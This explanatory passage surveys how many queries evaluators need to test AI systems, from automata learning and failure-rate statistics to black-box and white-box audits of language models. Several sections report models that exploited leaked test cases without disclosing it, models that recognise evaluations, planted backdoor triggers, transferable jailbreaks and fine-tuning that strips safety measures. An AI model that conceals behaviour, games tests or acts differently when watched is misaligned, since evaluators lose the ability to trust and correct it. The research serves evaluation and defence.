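Rovers, a domain about planetary exploration vehicles, has nine actions, so the number of queries would fall from 370 to 2 × 9 = 18. Verma and Srivastava implemented only plan outcome queries and left tests of the other kind to future work, so the figures in the last column were calculated as twice the number of actions, not measured.

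The real number would probably be somewhat higher. The argument works only if the response lists all the preconditions of the failed action, as in the paper's formal definition. In the paper's informal description, however, the system reports a precondition that was not satisfied. If it reports only one at a time, the evaluator has to fix that one and try again, perhaps once for every precondition.

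Two queries may also be too few to find all the effects. Suppose that loading a parcel always leaves the bay's light on. The evaluator can see this effect only in a run that starts with the light off. If the action always turned the light off instead, the run would have to start with the light on. The evaluator may therefore need two successful runs, with the facts that are not preconditions true in one and false in the other. That would make 27 queries for Rovers, still far below 370, and the total would still grow only with the number of actions.

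### Why the same complexity class can hide very different burdens

To compare the burden on the system, Verma and Srivastava imagine that it has stored every possible transition in a table. Each row gives a state, an action, the state that results, and whether the action worked. Answering a query then means searching a database, and computer scientists classify such searches by how fast the work grows. Both kinds of query fall into the same three classes:

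- **If the table grows but the query stays the same**, the class is AC⁰. A circuit with a fixed number of layers can find the answer however large the table is, as long as it can have enough components working side by side.
- **If the query grows but the table stays the same**, the class is ALOGTIME. Roughly, a highly parallel machine needs time that grows only with the logarithm of the query's length.
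- **If both grow**, the class is PTIME. The time grows no faster than some fixed power of their combined size.

Plan outcome queries fall into the last two classes only if they are written in a compact form that reuses the same six variables at every step. If each step uses new variables, the queries are only guaranteed to be in PSPACE, a class that limits memory but may allow running time to grow exponentially.

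These results suggest that the two kinds of query are about equally demanding, but they measure only how the work grows with the size of the table. If 30 facts about a building can each be true or false independently, the table covers 2³⁰ states, or about a billion. The system has to look up only three transitions to report what happens after three instructions, but it has to check about half a billion states to establish that a fact is a precondition, because the action must fail in every state where the fact is false. Both amounts of work grow no faster than a small power of the table's size, so both queries fall into the same class.

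Verma and Srivastava acknowledge that simulators almost never have such a table. A robot that can learn what an action does only by trying it can still answer a plan outcome query by carrying out the plan, but to answer an action precondition query, it would have to try the action in every possible state.

This burden depends on the robot's design. A robot that runs on a planning program may already contain a list of preconditions that it can return, but one that runs on a trained neural network usually has no such list. Requiring every system to explain its failures would therefore favour some designs, whereas Srivastava wanted evaluation to work for any design. A developer could also do the search in a simulator beforehand and store the results. The evaluator would then need fewer queries, but the total number of runs might be higher, and the evaluator would not have seen most of them.

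### Asking when the system would succeed

Srivastava asks in which situations a manufacturing robot could create an assembly. This question is more ambitious because it concerns a whole task. To answer it fully, the robot would have to consider every sequence of actions that might produce the assembly, from every starting situation.

Language models can at least attempt an answer in words. *The Self-Execution Benchmark* (2025) includes a similar task, in which a model must write a question that it could not answer itself. Nearly all the models produced factual questions that they were clearly able to answer. They were also poor at predicting whether they would refuse a request and which questions would be difficult for them.

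Most researchers have studied the simpler question of how likely the model is to succeed at a particular task. There are two ways to assess the model's estimates. One is to compare the average estimate with the actual success rate, which shows whether the model is overconfident. The other is to calculate AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen success received a higher estimate than a randomly chosen failure. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1. Discrimination matters more to an evaluator, who can subtract 30 from estimates that are always 30 points too high but has no similar fix for estimates that are as high for failures as for successes.

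In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked models from the Llama, GPT and Claude families to estimate their chances of success on 1,140 short Python tasks before attempting them. All the models were overconfident, though most discriminated better than chance. In a second experiment, the models chose whether to accept contracts that paid $1 for correct code and cost $1 for wrong code. The experiment used 512 sequences of nine contracts, and the model had an even chance of being able to fulfil each contract. Every model still overestimated its chances after seeing its earlier failures, but some, including Claude Sonnet 3.5, learned to accept fewer contracts and made more money. The models' choices were broadly consistent with their stated estimates, which is some evidence that they honestly reported the confidence they acted on.

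In the third experiment, Barkan and colleagues used 499 longer software repairs from the benchmark SWE-bench Verified and asked ten models for a new estimate after every step. Only four of the models discriminated significantly better after finishing than after their first step, although the researchers had expected the estimates to improve as the work went on. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked.

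In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) found larger errors on 100 harder repairs from SWE-bench Pro. A second copy of each model estimated the chance of success, either before the repair or after reading the finished code. In another version, the copy had to look for bugs before estimating.

| Model | Actual success | Estimate before | Estimate after | Estimate after looking for bugs |
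|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 70% | 73% | 61% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 99% | 77% | 62% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 64% | 61% | 47% |

AUROC was between 0.51 and 0.64 in all nine cases. Seeing the finished code did not clearly help. For all three models, AUROC was slightly lower than for estimates made before the repair, though the differences were within the margin of error. Kaddour and colleagues suspect that plausible-looking code raises the reviewing copy's confidence. In one case, the model put the chance of success at 45% before the repair, on the grounds that it might not find the right setting without an outside reference. After reading the code, the reviewing copy put it at 82%, but the repair failed.

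By a rough calculation, such estimates save few runs. Suppose an evaluator collects estimates for thousands of tasks, runs only some of them, and uses the estimates to make the measured success rate more precise. If the estimates for successes and failures follow similar bell curves, an AUROC of 0.62 and a success rate of 35% correspond to a correlation of about 0.2 between estimates and outcomes. The evaluator could then reach the same precision with about 4% fewer runs.

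Better estimates are possible, but they may come too late to save any runs. In *Last Step Matters*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested five open-weight models on difficult research questions, most of which required long web searches. The models' stated confidence reached an average AUROC of 0.85 when they had finished, but no measure of uncertainty exceeded 0.60 at the halfway point. Li and colleagues attribute this partly to models changing direction. In 87% of the runs on one English-language benchmark, the model abandoned at least one line of search, so its earlier confidence applied to an approach it no longer used. An evaluator could still use the final estimates to decide which answers to check first.

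### Is the answer about this particular system?

A model's estimate of its own success may be predictive without reflecting any self-knowledge. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) warns that scores pooled over many tasks mix foresight with differences in task difficulty. A model that gives low estimates for hard tasks will score above chance, but another model or an experienced programmer might do the same.

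In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) tested whether nine models from six laboratories, including the newer Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5, could predict their own behaviour. They measured how often each model behaved in certain ways in different situations, such as abandoning a correct answer when a user objected, and then asked it to predict those rates. The average correlation between the predictions and the measured behaviour was only 0.04. It rose to 0.24 when the models could see the exact test questions, and was 0.28 when Blandfort and Pawar asked the models about "capable AI agents in general" instead of themselves.

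The models' predictions seem reasonably accurate for AI assistants in general but capture little of how each model differs. Asking a model about itself consistently made its answers more flattering. For harmful behaviours, the predicted rates were 15 percentage points lower than when the same question was about AI agents in general.

The best predictor of the target model's behaviour was the average measured behaviour of the other models, with a correlation of 0.53. An evaluator who already has test results for similar systems may therefore learn more from those than from asking the new system about itself. This works less well where models differ most. On one test of whether customer-service agents follow company policy, the other models' behaviour had no predictive value.

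Some evidence suggests that training can produce real self-knowledge. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment by Binder and colleagues in which models trained to predict their own behaviour predicted it better than other models trained to predict the same behaviour. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, contrasts this with a study of grammar in which a model's judgements matched its own internal probabilities no better than they matched those of other models. Blandfort and Pawar found that training a model on a record of its own behaviour could improve its predictions of that behaviour. However, the training also changed the behaviour, so the model was partly describing how it had behaved before the training, and the improvement did not carry over broadly to other behaviours.

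### What it costs to check a richer answer

Some answers are much easier to check than to discover. Suppose the delivery robot reports that loading has exactly two preconditions, that the truck is at the bay and that the parcel is at the bay. If the interrogation module's assumptions hold, the evaluator can check this in four runs. Two runs meet both conditions, one with all other facts true and one with all other facts false, as far as the simulator allows. If loading works both times, the robot has not left out a precondition. The other two runs each break one of the stated conditions, and loading should fail. Checking *k* preconditions this way takes *k* + 2 runs, however many predicates the vocabulary contains. Deliberately false answers are harder to detect, because a system that gives them might also behave differently during the check.

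A language model's claim that it can handle a whole class of software repairs takes much more work to check than a claim about one repair. Success on one repair does not guarantee success on another, so the evaluator has to test a random sample. If the model would fail at 5% of the repairs, the evaluator needs 59 runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. They would need the same 59 runs if they had never asked the model. The model's answer could reduce that number by identifying the repairs most likely to fail, but only if the evaluator already has evidence that its predictions distinguish failures from successes.

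## How many queries are needed when a system can only be run and watched?

An evaluator may only be able to run a system and watch what comes out, with no simulator whose state they can read and no explanations from the system. Mathematical results going back to the 1950s limit what they can learn this way, whatever the system's design. The limits depend heavily on the claim being tested. Proving that a machine never misbehaves can take exponentially many queries, but the number needed to show that it rarely misbehaves doesn't depend on the machine.

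### Sealed machines and the combination lock

A finite-state machine has a fixed number of internal states. Each input makes it produce an output and either change state or stay in the same one. The output and the next state depend only on the input and the current state. In 1956 Edward Moore published a paper on "gedanken-experiments", or thought experiments, about what someone can learn by pressing the buttons of such a machine without opening it. Lee and Yannakakis credit him in *Conformance Testing* with the basic framework for testing problems. They also explain that an evaluator always needs some assumptions, because for any finite test it is easy to construct a faulty machine that gives the right outputs during the test and wrong ones afterwards.

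The standard hard case is the combination lock. Suppose a delivery robot's parcel compartment has a keypad with ten digits, and the keypad jams permanently after one secret eight-digit sequence. Each correct digit moves the lock one state forward, and a wrong digit sends it back to the start. The keypad doesn't show the lock's progress. The lock has only nine states, but there are 100 million possible eight-digit sequences.

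*Black Box Checking* (Peled, Vardi and Yannakakis, 1999) proves that no choice of inputs avoids this search. If a fixed strategy makes fewer than 10⁸ key presses on a keypad that never jams, it misses at least one eight-digit sequence. A keypad that jams only after that sequence would have given the same responses, so the evaluator cannot tell the two keypads apart. Trying every sequence at one per second takes more than three years. An evaluator who stops after a million has a 1% chance of having found a code chosen at random.

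Someone who can read the machine's transition table, which lists the next state for every state and input, can trace the path to the jam by looking through only 90 entries. A tip from an insider helps almost as much, because the evaluator can enter the eight digits and then confirm with at most ten more presses that no key works.

Verma and colleagues' interrogation module needs far fewer queries because it can set the starting state and read the final state of each run. If the lock displayed its current state, an evaluator could find the code one digit at a time, in at most 360 presses.

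### Learning a machine with a teacher's help

Dana Angluin defined several types of query and studied which ones make it possible to learn an unknown machine efficiently. Two types matter here. In a membership query, the learner gives the machine a sequence of inputs and observes the result. In an equivalence query, the learner proposes a complete model of the machine to an oracle, an imagined source of correct answers that researchers often call a teacher. The oracle either confirms the model or returns a counterexample, a sequence of inputs on which the model and the machine disagree.

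Angluin showed that neither membership queries nor equivalence queries are enough on their own to learn a machine efficiently. With membership queries alone, the machine may behave like a combination lock, and the number of queries needed to find its code can grow exponentially. If the learner also has no limit on the machine's size, no finite number of membership queries is enough. The number can also grow exponentially with equivalence queries alone. With both types, her L* algorithm learns the machine using a number of queries that grows polynomially (no faster than a fixed power) with the machine's size and the length of the counterexamples.

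A machine with three states shows how L* works. A sealed controller has two buttons, A and B, and a warning light. The light comes on after two presses of A in a row and then stays on. L* begins by trying no presses, one press of A and one press of B. The light stays off each time, so L* proposes a one-state model in which the light never comes on. The oracle returns the counterexample AA.

L* now compares "no presses" with "A". The light is off after both, but one more A turns it on only in the second case, so these must be different states. The algorithm adds a column to its table for the effect of one more A and fills in the gaps with membership queries:

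| Presses so far | Light now | Light after one more A |
|---|---|---|
| None | Off | Off |
| A | Off | On |
| AA | On | On |
| B | Off | Off |
| AB | Off | Off |
| AAA | On | On |
| AAB | On | On |

The top three rows are all different, so the model has three states. The other four rows show where the remaining presses lead. For example, the row for AB matches the row for no presses, so pressing B after A returns the controller to its starting state. The oracle confirms that the resulting model is correct. L* has used 11 membership queries and two equivalence queries.

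The method works because states can be defined by behavior alone. *Active Automata Learning with Advice* (2025) explains that two input sequences lead to the same state of the smallest possible model exactly when every continuation gives the same result after both. The evaluator can therefore recover these states without seeing inside the system, though the real controller may be built quite differently.

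The combination lock is still hard to test despite Angluin's result. L*'s first hypothesis would be that the keypad never jams, and the oracle would return a counterexample containing the secret code. No real system comes with such an oracle, so a tester would have to find the code by exponential search.

In practice, evaluators replace the oracle with more tests, so the models they learn are only as reliable as those tests. According to *Model Learning* (2017), a review article, a membership query on real software means resetting it and running a sequence of inputs, and a finite set of test sequences approximates an equivalence query. Researchers have learned models of bank cards and of the networking code in Windows 8 this way.

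### What a reset is worth

Every membership query above begins with the controller in its starting state. Without a reset, the light would stay on permanently once the evaluator pressed A twice, and they could no longer observe how the controller behaves when the light is off.

A reset is easier to replace if the machine can get from every state to every other. In *Inference of Finite Automata Using Homing Sequences* (1993), Rivest and Schapire use a homing sequence, a series of inputs whose outputs show which state the machine has ended in, even if the evaluator did not know where it began. One press is enough for a gate that switches between open and closed and displays its new position. Whenever the homing sequence produces the same outputs, the machine is in the same state, and the evaluator can use that state as a starting point. Their algorithm runs a separate copy of L* for each possible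 sequence of outputs, so it may have to split its queries among as many copies as the machine has states. It still needs counterexamples from a teacher, except for a special class of machines.

Lee and Yannakakis give test lengths for conformance testing, a related problem in which the evaluator has a specification and checks whether the machine matches it. Suppose the specification has *n* states and *p* inputs, and the machine has no more states than the specification. If the evaluator can reliably reset the machine, a test whose length grows as *pn*³ is enough, and some machines need one that long. If the reset might be faulty, the best method they describe is randomized and needs a length of about *pn*³ + *n*⁴ log *n*. Both lengths are polynomial, but for 100 states and ten inputs the first is 10 million and the second is several hundred million, ignoring constant factors, so a reliable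 reset can save a lot of testing.

### What a limit on size is worth

The assumption that the machine has no extra states matters more than the reset. A faulty or dishonest implementation could contain states missing from the specification, and some of those states could form a combination lock.

Vasilevskii and Chow independently developed a test for this case in the 1970s. Chow's *Testing Software Design Modeled by Finite-State Machines* applied it to the control structure of software. The test visits every state in the specification, tries every input there, and checks which state the machine has reached. To look for extra states, it also tries every sequence of inputs up to a certain length from each known state.

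If the specification has *l* states and the real machine may have up to *n*, the length of the test grows as *l*²*n* × *p*ⁿ⁻ˡ⁺¹. With ten inputs, each further state that the evaluator allows for makes the test at least ten times as long. For a specification with 20 states, ignoring constant factors, this gives:

| Extra states allowed for | Approximate number of inputs |
|---|---|
| 0 | 80,000 |
| 2 | 8.8 million |
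| 5 | 10 billion |

Later methods have not removed this exponential growth. *Conformance Testing of Mealy Machines Under Input Restrictions* (2022) covers machines that only ever receive certain input sequences, and its limit on the number of tests contains a similar exponential term.

A developer who can credibly limit how many states a system has therefore helps the evaluator, because the limit narrows the set of possible systems. Like the evidence that a robot has no access to a clock, this limit has to come from outside the test.

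### Checking one property instead of learning everything

An evaluator often has no specification and wants to check only one property, such as that the compartment never opens while the robot is moving. Peled and colleagues had this situation in mind when they wrote about a user who must run acceptance tests without access to the design. They assume that the system is deterministic, that the evaluator can reset it and knows all its inputs, and that it has at most *n* states. Their best method combines learning and testing:

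1. L* proposes a model of the system.
2. A program searches the model for a sequence of inputs that violates the property.
3. If it finds one, the evaluator tries it on the real system. Either the violation is real, or the sequence is a counterexample that improves the model.
4. If the model contains no violation, the evaluator runs the Vasilevskii–Chow test to look for differences between the model and the system, allowing for one more state each time until the limit of *n* is reached.
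5. Any difference also goes back to L* as a counterexample.

Finding a violation takes far fewer steps than ruling one out. If the system has four states and ten inputs, but the evaluator can only be sure that it has at most 12 states, the formulas give about 640,000 steps to find an existing violation and 64 billion to rule one out, again ignoring constants. The first figure depends on the actual number of states, and the second on how uncertain the evaluator is about that number.

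Without a limit on the number of states, the evaluator can run the procedure for as long as time permits. If it finds no violation of a property like this one, the evaluator can conclude only that either the property holds or the system and its shortest violation are both larger than a certain size.

Peled and colleagues call combination locks "rather pathological" and show that, for almost all machines whose transitions and outputs are chosen at random, a test of polynomial length finds any violation that exists. This is reassuring about accidental faults to the extent that real systems resemble random machines. It does not help against someone who deliberately hides a fault, because that person would build a combination lock. Even for a random machine, confirming that there is no violation can take exponentially many steps.

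A backdoor is behaviour deliberately hidden in a neural network and activated by a planted trigger. *What Response Marginals Miss* (2026) notes that other inputs can activate the same backdoor, so an evaluator needs to find only one input that works, which may be easier than finding the planted trigger. The paper studies the smallest number of queries that guarantees finding such an input in the worst case, when the evaluator sees only the network's output labels. That number can differ between two backdoors even when every candidate trigger has the same success rate and every individual query has the same distribution of responses, so an evaluator cannot work it out from these statistics alone.

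### How many clean trials show that failures are rare?

Most evaluators cannot show that a system never fails, but they can put an upper limit on its failure rate. If a system fails independently in a fraction *p* of trials, the chance of no failures in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for *p* gives a 95% upper limit of about 3/*n* when no failures are seen, because the natural logarithm of 20 is about 3. Doctors use this "rule of three" for complications that have not yet occurred. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) traces the discussion back to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand, who stressed that seeing no events does not show that the risk is zero.

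To show that a delivery robot fails less than once in a million trips, the evaluator needs about 3 million trips without a failure, however simple or complicated the robot is. If one trip fails, the total rises to about 4.7 million. At one minute per trip, a single robot would take 5.7 years to make 3 million trips, while a thousand copies of its software in a simulator could finish in 50 hours.

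*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies this arithmetic to eight test suites for language models. If a model safely handles all 520 harmful requests in AdvBench, an evaluator can conclude with 95% confidence that its failure rate is no more than 0.57%. That is useful evidence about common failures, since a model that failed 1% of the time would pass all 520 only about once in 200 attempts. But a model that failed 0.1% of the time would pass 59% of the time. Ruling out that rate with the same confidence takes about 3,000 prompts, and the largest of the eight suites has 2,100.

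The rule of three treats all failures alike. A developer may care more about whether testing has missed a type of failure, since they can fix or plan for the types they have seen. The Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next trial shows something new is the number of results seen exactly once, divided by the number of trials. If 12 out of 1,000 sessions each showed a type of failure seen in no other session, the estimated chance that the next session shows another new type is about 1.2%.

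A developer who re-estimates the probability of unknown unknowns after every test session, and stops when it looks low enough, may be stopping because of a run of lucky results. Rachel Li, Hays and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, solve this with an upper limit that remains valid whenever the developer stops. On records of real sessions with coding agents, it was tighter than a Good–Turing limit, with or without a correction for repeated checking. The guarantee requires test sessions drawn independently of one another, either from real use or from a set of tasks whose difference from real use the developer knows.

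### What counts as a trial?

Test prompts are rarely independent. Authors often write many prompts from the same template, and a model that refuses one of these prompts is likely to refuse the others. Kaur uses a standard correction that divides the number of prompts by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of prompts per template and *ρ* is the correlation between their results. With 25 prompts per template and a correlation of only 0.1, AdvBench's 520 prompts would be equivalent to about 153 independent ones.

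Repeated attempts cause similar confusion. Anthropic's report on Claude 2 gave four harmful results for 328 prompts, but the company had sampled five responses to each prompt. Readers can work out the share of prompts that drew a harmful response, but not the share of responses that were harmful, which matters more to users. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) finds that developers also count in different ways. One OpenAI result covers repeated runs of a single task, Anthropic counts tasks on which a model gets 30 attempts, and in a report on Google's Gemini, the model gets between five and 30 attempts depending on difficulty. None of these counts can be used directly in the 3/*n* formula.

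The formula also assumes random sampling, which is a poor way to look for rare failures. A skilled tester who adapts each prompt to the last response may find a failure that a million random prompts would miss. Kaur argues that such a campaign counts as one trial, even if it contains a hundred prompts, because the prompts depend on each other. But one trial can be very informative. Suppose that a campaign succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones. A failed campaign is then nine times more likely with an acceptable model than with an unsafe one. It would take roughly 4,400 random prompts without a failure to provide equally strong evidence that a model's failure rate is 0.05% rather than 0.1%.

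These percentages are illustrative. To measure the first, the evaluator needs a model known to have the dangerous capability. Kaur finds that laboratories often build such models but almost never report how often their testers succeed against them. The second is harder to measure because it requires models the evaluator already knows to be acceptable.

### What carries over to language models?

The rule of three carries over most easily, because it doesn't depend on the number of possible inputs and allows for random responses. The evaluator still has to draw prompts from the conditions the claim is about. Kaur compared two benchmarks of harmful requests with 9,089 real user queries and found that the benchmark prompts were about three times as similar to each other as to the queries. A clean result on these benchmarks is therefore weak evidence about ordinary use. The comparison doesn't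 show that the benchmarks differ from real attacks, since most of the queries were ordinary requests.

The exponential limits also apply to language models, with much larger numbers. These models read text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10⁴⁰ possible eight-token prompts, compared with 10⁸ codes for the keypad, so nobody can rule out a secret trigger phrase by trying every prompt.

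L* and the Vasilevskii–Chow test are much harder to apply to a language model, because both assume that the same inputs always give the same outputs, and a language model usually picks its words partly at random. Evaluators can repeat each query and compare how often different responses occur, but this multiplies the number of queries. *ATLAS* (Lopez-Miguel, Happe and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to help simplify the huge range of inputs and outputs before applying automata learning to AI agents. The learned automaton can be easy to read, but it doesn't show any difference in behaviour between situations that the simplification merged.

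A limit on the number of states doesn't help either. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) points out that a language model is finite by itself, but can carry out any possible computation when its harness connects it to an external memory. The paper concludes that nobody can decide or certify the safety of such a system after it has been built. This result assumes unlimited memory, whereas a real agent has finite disk space and time. The difference hardly matters in practice for this kind of testing, because a single gigabyte of memory has 2^8,000,000,000 possible contents and the size of the test grows exponentially with the number of extra states.

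Memory that lasts between sessions also weakens statistical claims, because the sessions are no longer independent trials. Wiping it before each test solves this, but the results then describe an agent that always starts without memory of earlier sessions.

*Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) calculates how much keeping progress after a failure can raise an agent's chance of completing a dangerous task with several steps. Suppose the task has four steps, and each attempt at a step has a 0.1% chance of success. With 100 attempts in total, an agent that returns to the beginning after every failure has about a one in 10 billion chance of finishing. If it keeps its progress, the chance is about four in a million, or 40,000 times higher.

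The same test results therefore support very different claims, depending on whether failure erases the agent's progress. Suppose an evaluator starts an agent ten times at each of the four steps and it fails every time. If failure erases all progress, the evaluator can conclude with 97.5% confidence that the agent has at most a 1% chance of completing the task within 169 attempts. The same bound covers only ten attempts if failure doesn't erase all progress. Both figures assume that the agent is never more likely to succeed at a step in real use than it was in the test, whatever has happened before. The test does not check this assumption, and an agent that learns from its failures could break it.

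### Do the new impossibility results hold in practice?

Several papers from 2026 argue that black-box testing has fundamental limits. The most detailed, Vishal Srivastava's *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, considers a model that behaves exactly like a safe one except on certain trigger inputs, which are rare in testing but common in use. One of his examples is a self-driving car that was tested in very little snow and then sold to someone in a snowy region.

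His first theorem covers an evaluator who draws *m* test inputs at random. If triggers make up a fraction *ε* of test inputs and *δ* of real ones, and *L* is the difference in average harm between trigger inputs and others, then the evaluator's expected error for either the safe or the unsafe model is at least

(*δL*/4)(1 − *ε*)ᵐ.

Suppose that one test drive in 10,000 has snow, the evaluator observes 1,000 drives, and the unsafe car fails on every snowy drive but never otherwise. For a customer who always drives in snow, the expected error is at least 22.6 percentage points. The theorem is sound, and it is a good argument against relying on random samples from the wrong conditions. But it does not limit an evaluator who chooses the conditions, such as one who thinks of snow and tests the car in it.

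The second theorem does let the evaluator choose each input in light of earlier responses. To stop this from helping, Srivastava scatters the triggers over all possible inputs with no pattern, so every new query has the same chance *ε* of hitting one. The minimum error is then (*εL*/4)(1 − *mε*), which is only about 0.002 percentage points with the same numbers as before. Srivastava acknowledges that such triggers are, on average, just as rare in real use as in testing. Missing them therefore changes the estimated average risk very little, but it could still matter a great deal if a single failure were catastrophic.

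Triggers can be both impossible to find and common in use only if something outside the model supplies them. Srivastava's third theorem relies on a function that is practically impossible to reverse without a secret key. The deployment environment uses the key to add a valid code to every request, while the evaluator cannot produce such a code. This setup might describe a dishonest developer whose server marks customers' requests but not evaluators', and it seems much less likely to arise by accident. The theorem also depends on standard but unproven cryptographic assumptions.

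*Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) uses a similar argument to reach the more modest conclusion that behavioural tests can identify a set of models that comply under the tested conditions, but cannot establish that a model would comply under all conditions. The paper states that such tests are still informative. Whether real models recognise tests and change their behaviour is a separate empirical question.

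Srivastava recommends looking inside the model, and proves that an evaluator can estimate the risk in use with a probe that detects the trigger state from the model's internals. But this evaluator also receives a random sample of real inputs, which the black-box evaluator in the first theorem did not have. With a perfect probe, his formula guarantees an estimate within five percentage points, at 95% confidence, from about 39,500 real inputs and as many test inputs. An evaluator who could run the model on real inputs and score the harm in its outputs would need only 738 of them for the same guarantee, by a standard inequality that Srivastava also uses, without looking inside the model. In the secret-key example, every real request carries a valid code, so replaying one recorded request would expose the unsafe behaviour.

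## How much easier does transparency make evaluation?

Siddharth Srivastava expected more transparent systems to be easier to evaluate. Access to a system's internals makes new tests possible and can greatly reduce the number of runs needed to estimate very rare outputs. But in experiments where language models hid a behaviour or a secret, better prompting often helped auditors more than tools that read the internals did. An evaluator who can see every weight may still be unable to work out everything a model will do.

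### What does each level of access add?

An evaluator who sees only sampled text can run test sets, write attacks by hand, and use programs that search for harmful prompts by trial and error. Access to a different model's internals can also help. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) describes attacks that a program designs using the internals of an open model and that the attacker then tries on a closed one. Some of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 were developed this way. The main drawback of text-only access is the number of queries it requires, because the evaluator learns little from a failed attempt about how close it came to succeeding.

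Token probabilities provide that missing information. Suppose a model has a 0.1% chance of starting its reply to a harmful request with "Sure", and a new wording raises this to 2%. An evaluator who samples ten replies to each version will probably see only refusals. With the probabilities, the evaluator can see the increase after running each version once, and can then refine the new wording. However, sharing these probabilities creates the security risk for the developer that Charnock and colleagues describe.

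Many language models also write out their reasoning before they answer. This text is easy to use because anyone can read it, and it may reveal that a model noticed a leaked answer or suspected it was being tested. It is much better evidence of a problem than of the absence of one. Casper and colleagues note that language models' explanations of their decisions tend not to match how they reached them. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, 2025) cites experiments in which models exploited leaked test cases for coding problems without disclosing that they had done so.

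Reasoning text can also be more useful for evaluating one model than the next. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that the reasoning text of GPT-6 Astra had become less monitorable, meaning that misbehaviour is harder to detect by reading the text. A developer could therefore keep exposing the same kind of text while evaluators learn less from it.

Activations are the numbers a network computes while processing an input. Gradients show how much a small change to the input or the weights would change the output. With gradients, a program can calculate which changes to a prompt are most promising instead of trying them blindly. According to Casper and colleagues, the resulting prompts often look like gibberish, so a human tester is very unlikely to think of them.

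Activations allow a different kind of test. Casper and colleagues consider an auditor who wants to know whether a model panders to its users' politics. Sample conversations can only provide examples of the model pandering or not pandering. An auditor would have stronger evidence against pandering if no classifier could tell from the model's activations whether a user had seemed conservative or liberal, because the model could hardly adapt to something its activations did not encode. In practice, the auditor can only show that particular classifiers failed, and another might succeed.

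The opposite result is also hard to interpret. *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models* (2026) compares 11 models' activations with their answers as evidence of whether they recognise an evaluation. For Llama 3.2 1B, a probe (a small classifier trained on the activations) reached an AUROC of 0.873, while the model's answers were right only 50.8% of the time, close to guessing. An evaluator who saw only the answers would have concluded that the model could not recognise evaluations. However, the probe may have picked up differences between the prompts that don't affect the model's behaviour.

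Whether activations improve on token probabilities depends on what the evaluator is trying to detect. *Robustness of Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Vision-Language Models* (2026) tests methods for detecting false statements by LLaVA-1.5-13B, a model that answers questions about images. The paper classes methods based on output probabilities as black-box, but they are grey-box by the definition used here. Methods that used the model's internals scored 0.12 to 0.24 higher than these, on a scale where 1 is perfect, for errors that came from the model's language habits, but the two did about equally well for errors that depended on the image.

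### What can an evaluator do with the weights and the training records?

An evaluator with the weights can fine-tune the model, which means continuing its training on a small set of new examples. Casper and colleagues report that fine-tuning on a few harmful examples can almost entirely undo a language model's safety measures. This helps an evaluator find abilities the model still has but normally refuses to use. The results come from a modified model, so they are most relevant if a customer could fine-tune the model or a thief could steal it.

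Fine-tuning may also remove the need to guess a secret trigger. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) brings out planted behaviours by adjusting a limited number of a model's parameters on a small, fixed set of prompts and completions. These examples do not have to closely resemble the planted behaviour. The results come from controlled settings, and it is not yet clear how the method compares with other ways of auditing.

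Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, leave the suspect model unchanged and train a public model to imitate it:

1. The evaluator runs the suspect model on a small collection of harmless texts and records its activations.
2. The evaluator fine-tunes the public model until it produces similar activations on those texts.
3. Both models process new prompts, and the evaluator measures how far their activations still differ.

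The public model learns the suspect model's ordinary behaviour but not its hidden behaviour, because the harmless texts never trigger it. Trigger prompts therefore produce a large difference between the two models. Prompts with a similar meaning do too, so the evaluator doesn't need to find the exact trigger. Haselhorst and colleagues report that the method worked reliably on models they made and on models made by others. But it needs a suitable public model, which may not exist for a new kind of system.

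Access to weights creates the greatest security burden. Tlaie and Farrell (2025), in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, warn that attackers could use a remote evaluation to steal a model or tamper with it. They would prefer evaluators to work on the developer's premises but consider this currently unfeasible. Casper and colleagues suggest "de facto white-box access", in which evaluators send their analyses to the developer's servers and receive the results but cannot copy the weights. This still requires care, because some results can be used to reconstruct the weights.

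Auditors can use training data and documents to learn how a system came to behave as it does. Cen and Alur give the example of Facebook's news feed. Around 2017, one of the feed's ranking formulas gave emoji reactions five times as much weight as likes. Facebook's own data scientists found that posts with many angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation and other low-quality content, but the public learned of this only in 2021, from a whistleblower. An auditor who had seen the formula could have asked the company to justify it years earlier. However, nobody could have worked out its full effect on the feed from the formula alone. Cen and Alur also consider training procedures perhaps the most valuable trade secret an auditor might ask for.

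### Is black-box access insufficient or the necessary minimum?

Casper and colleagues state in their paper's title that black-box access is insufficient for rigorous audits, while Cen and Alur conclude that every auditor should have at least black-box access. These positions are compatible. Cen and Alur themselves write that black-box access is not always sufficient, and they cite Casper and colleagues on its limits.

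The two papers differ more on what access an auditor should request by default. Casper and colleagues recommend deeper access whenever an audit calls for more scrutiny, even if customers will only use the system as a black box. Cen and Alur would have the auditor first define the claim and the acceptable error rates, then request only the additional access needed to test that claim. They think full access to how a developer builds its systems is often unnecessary, since nobody can design a separate audit for every system.

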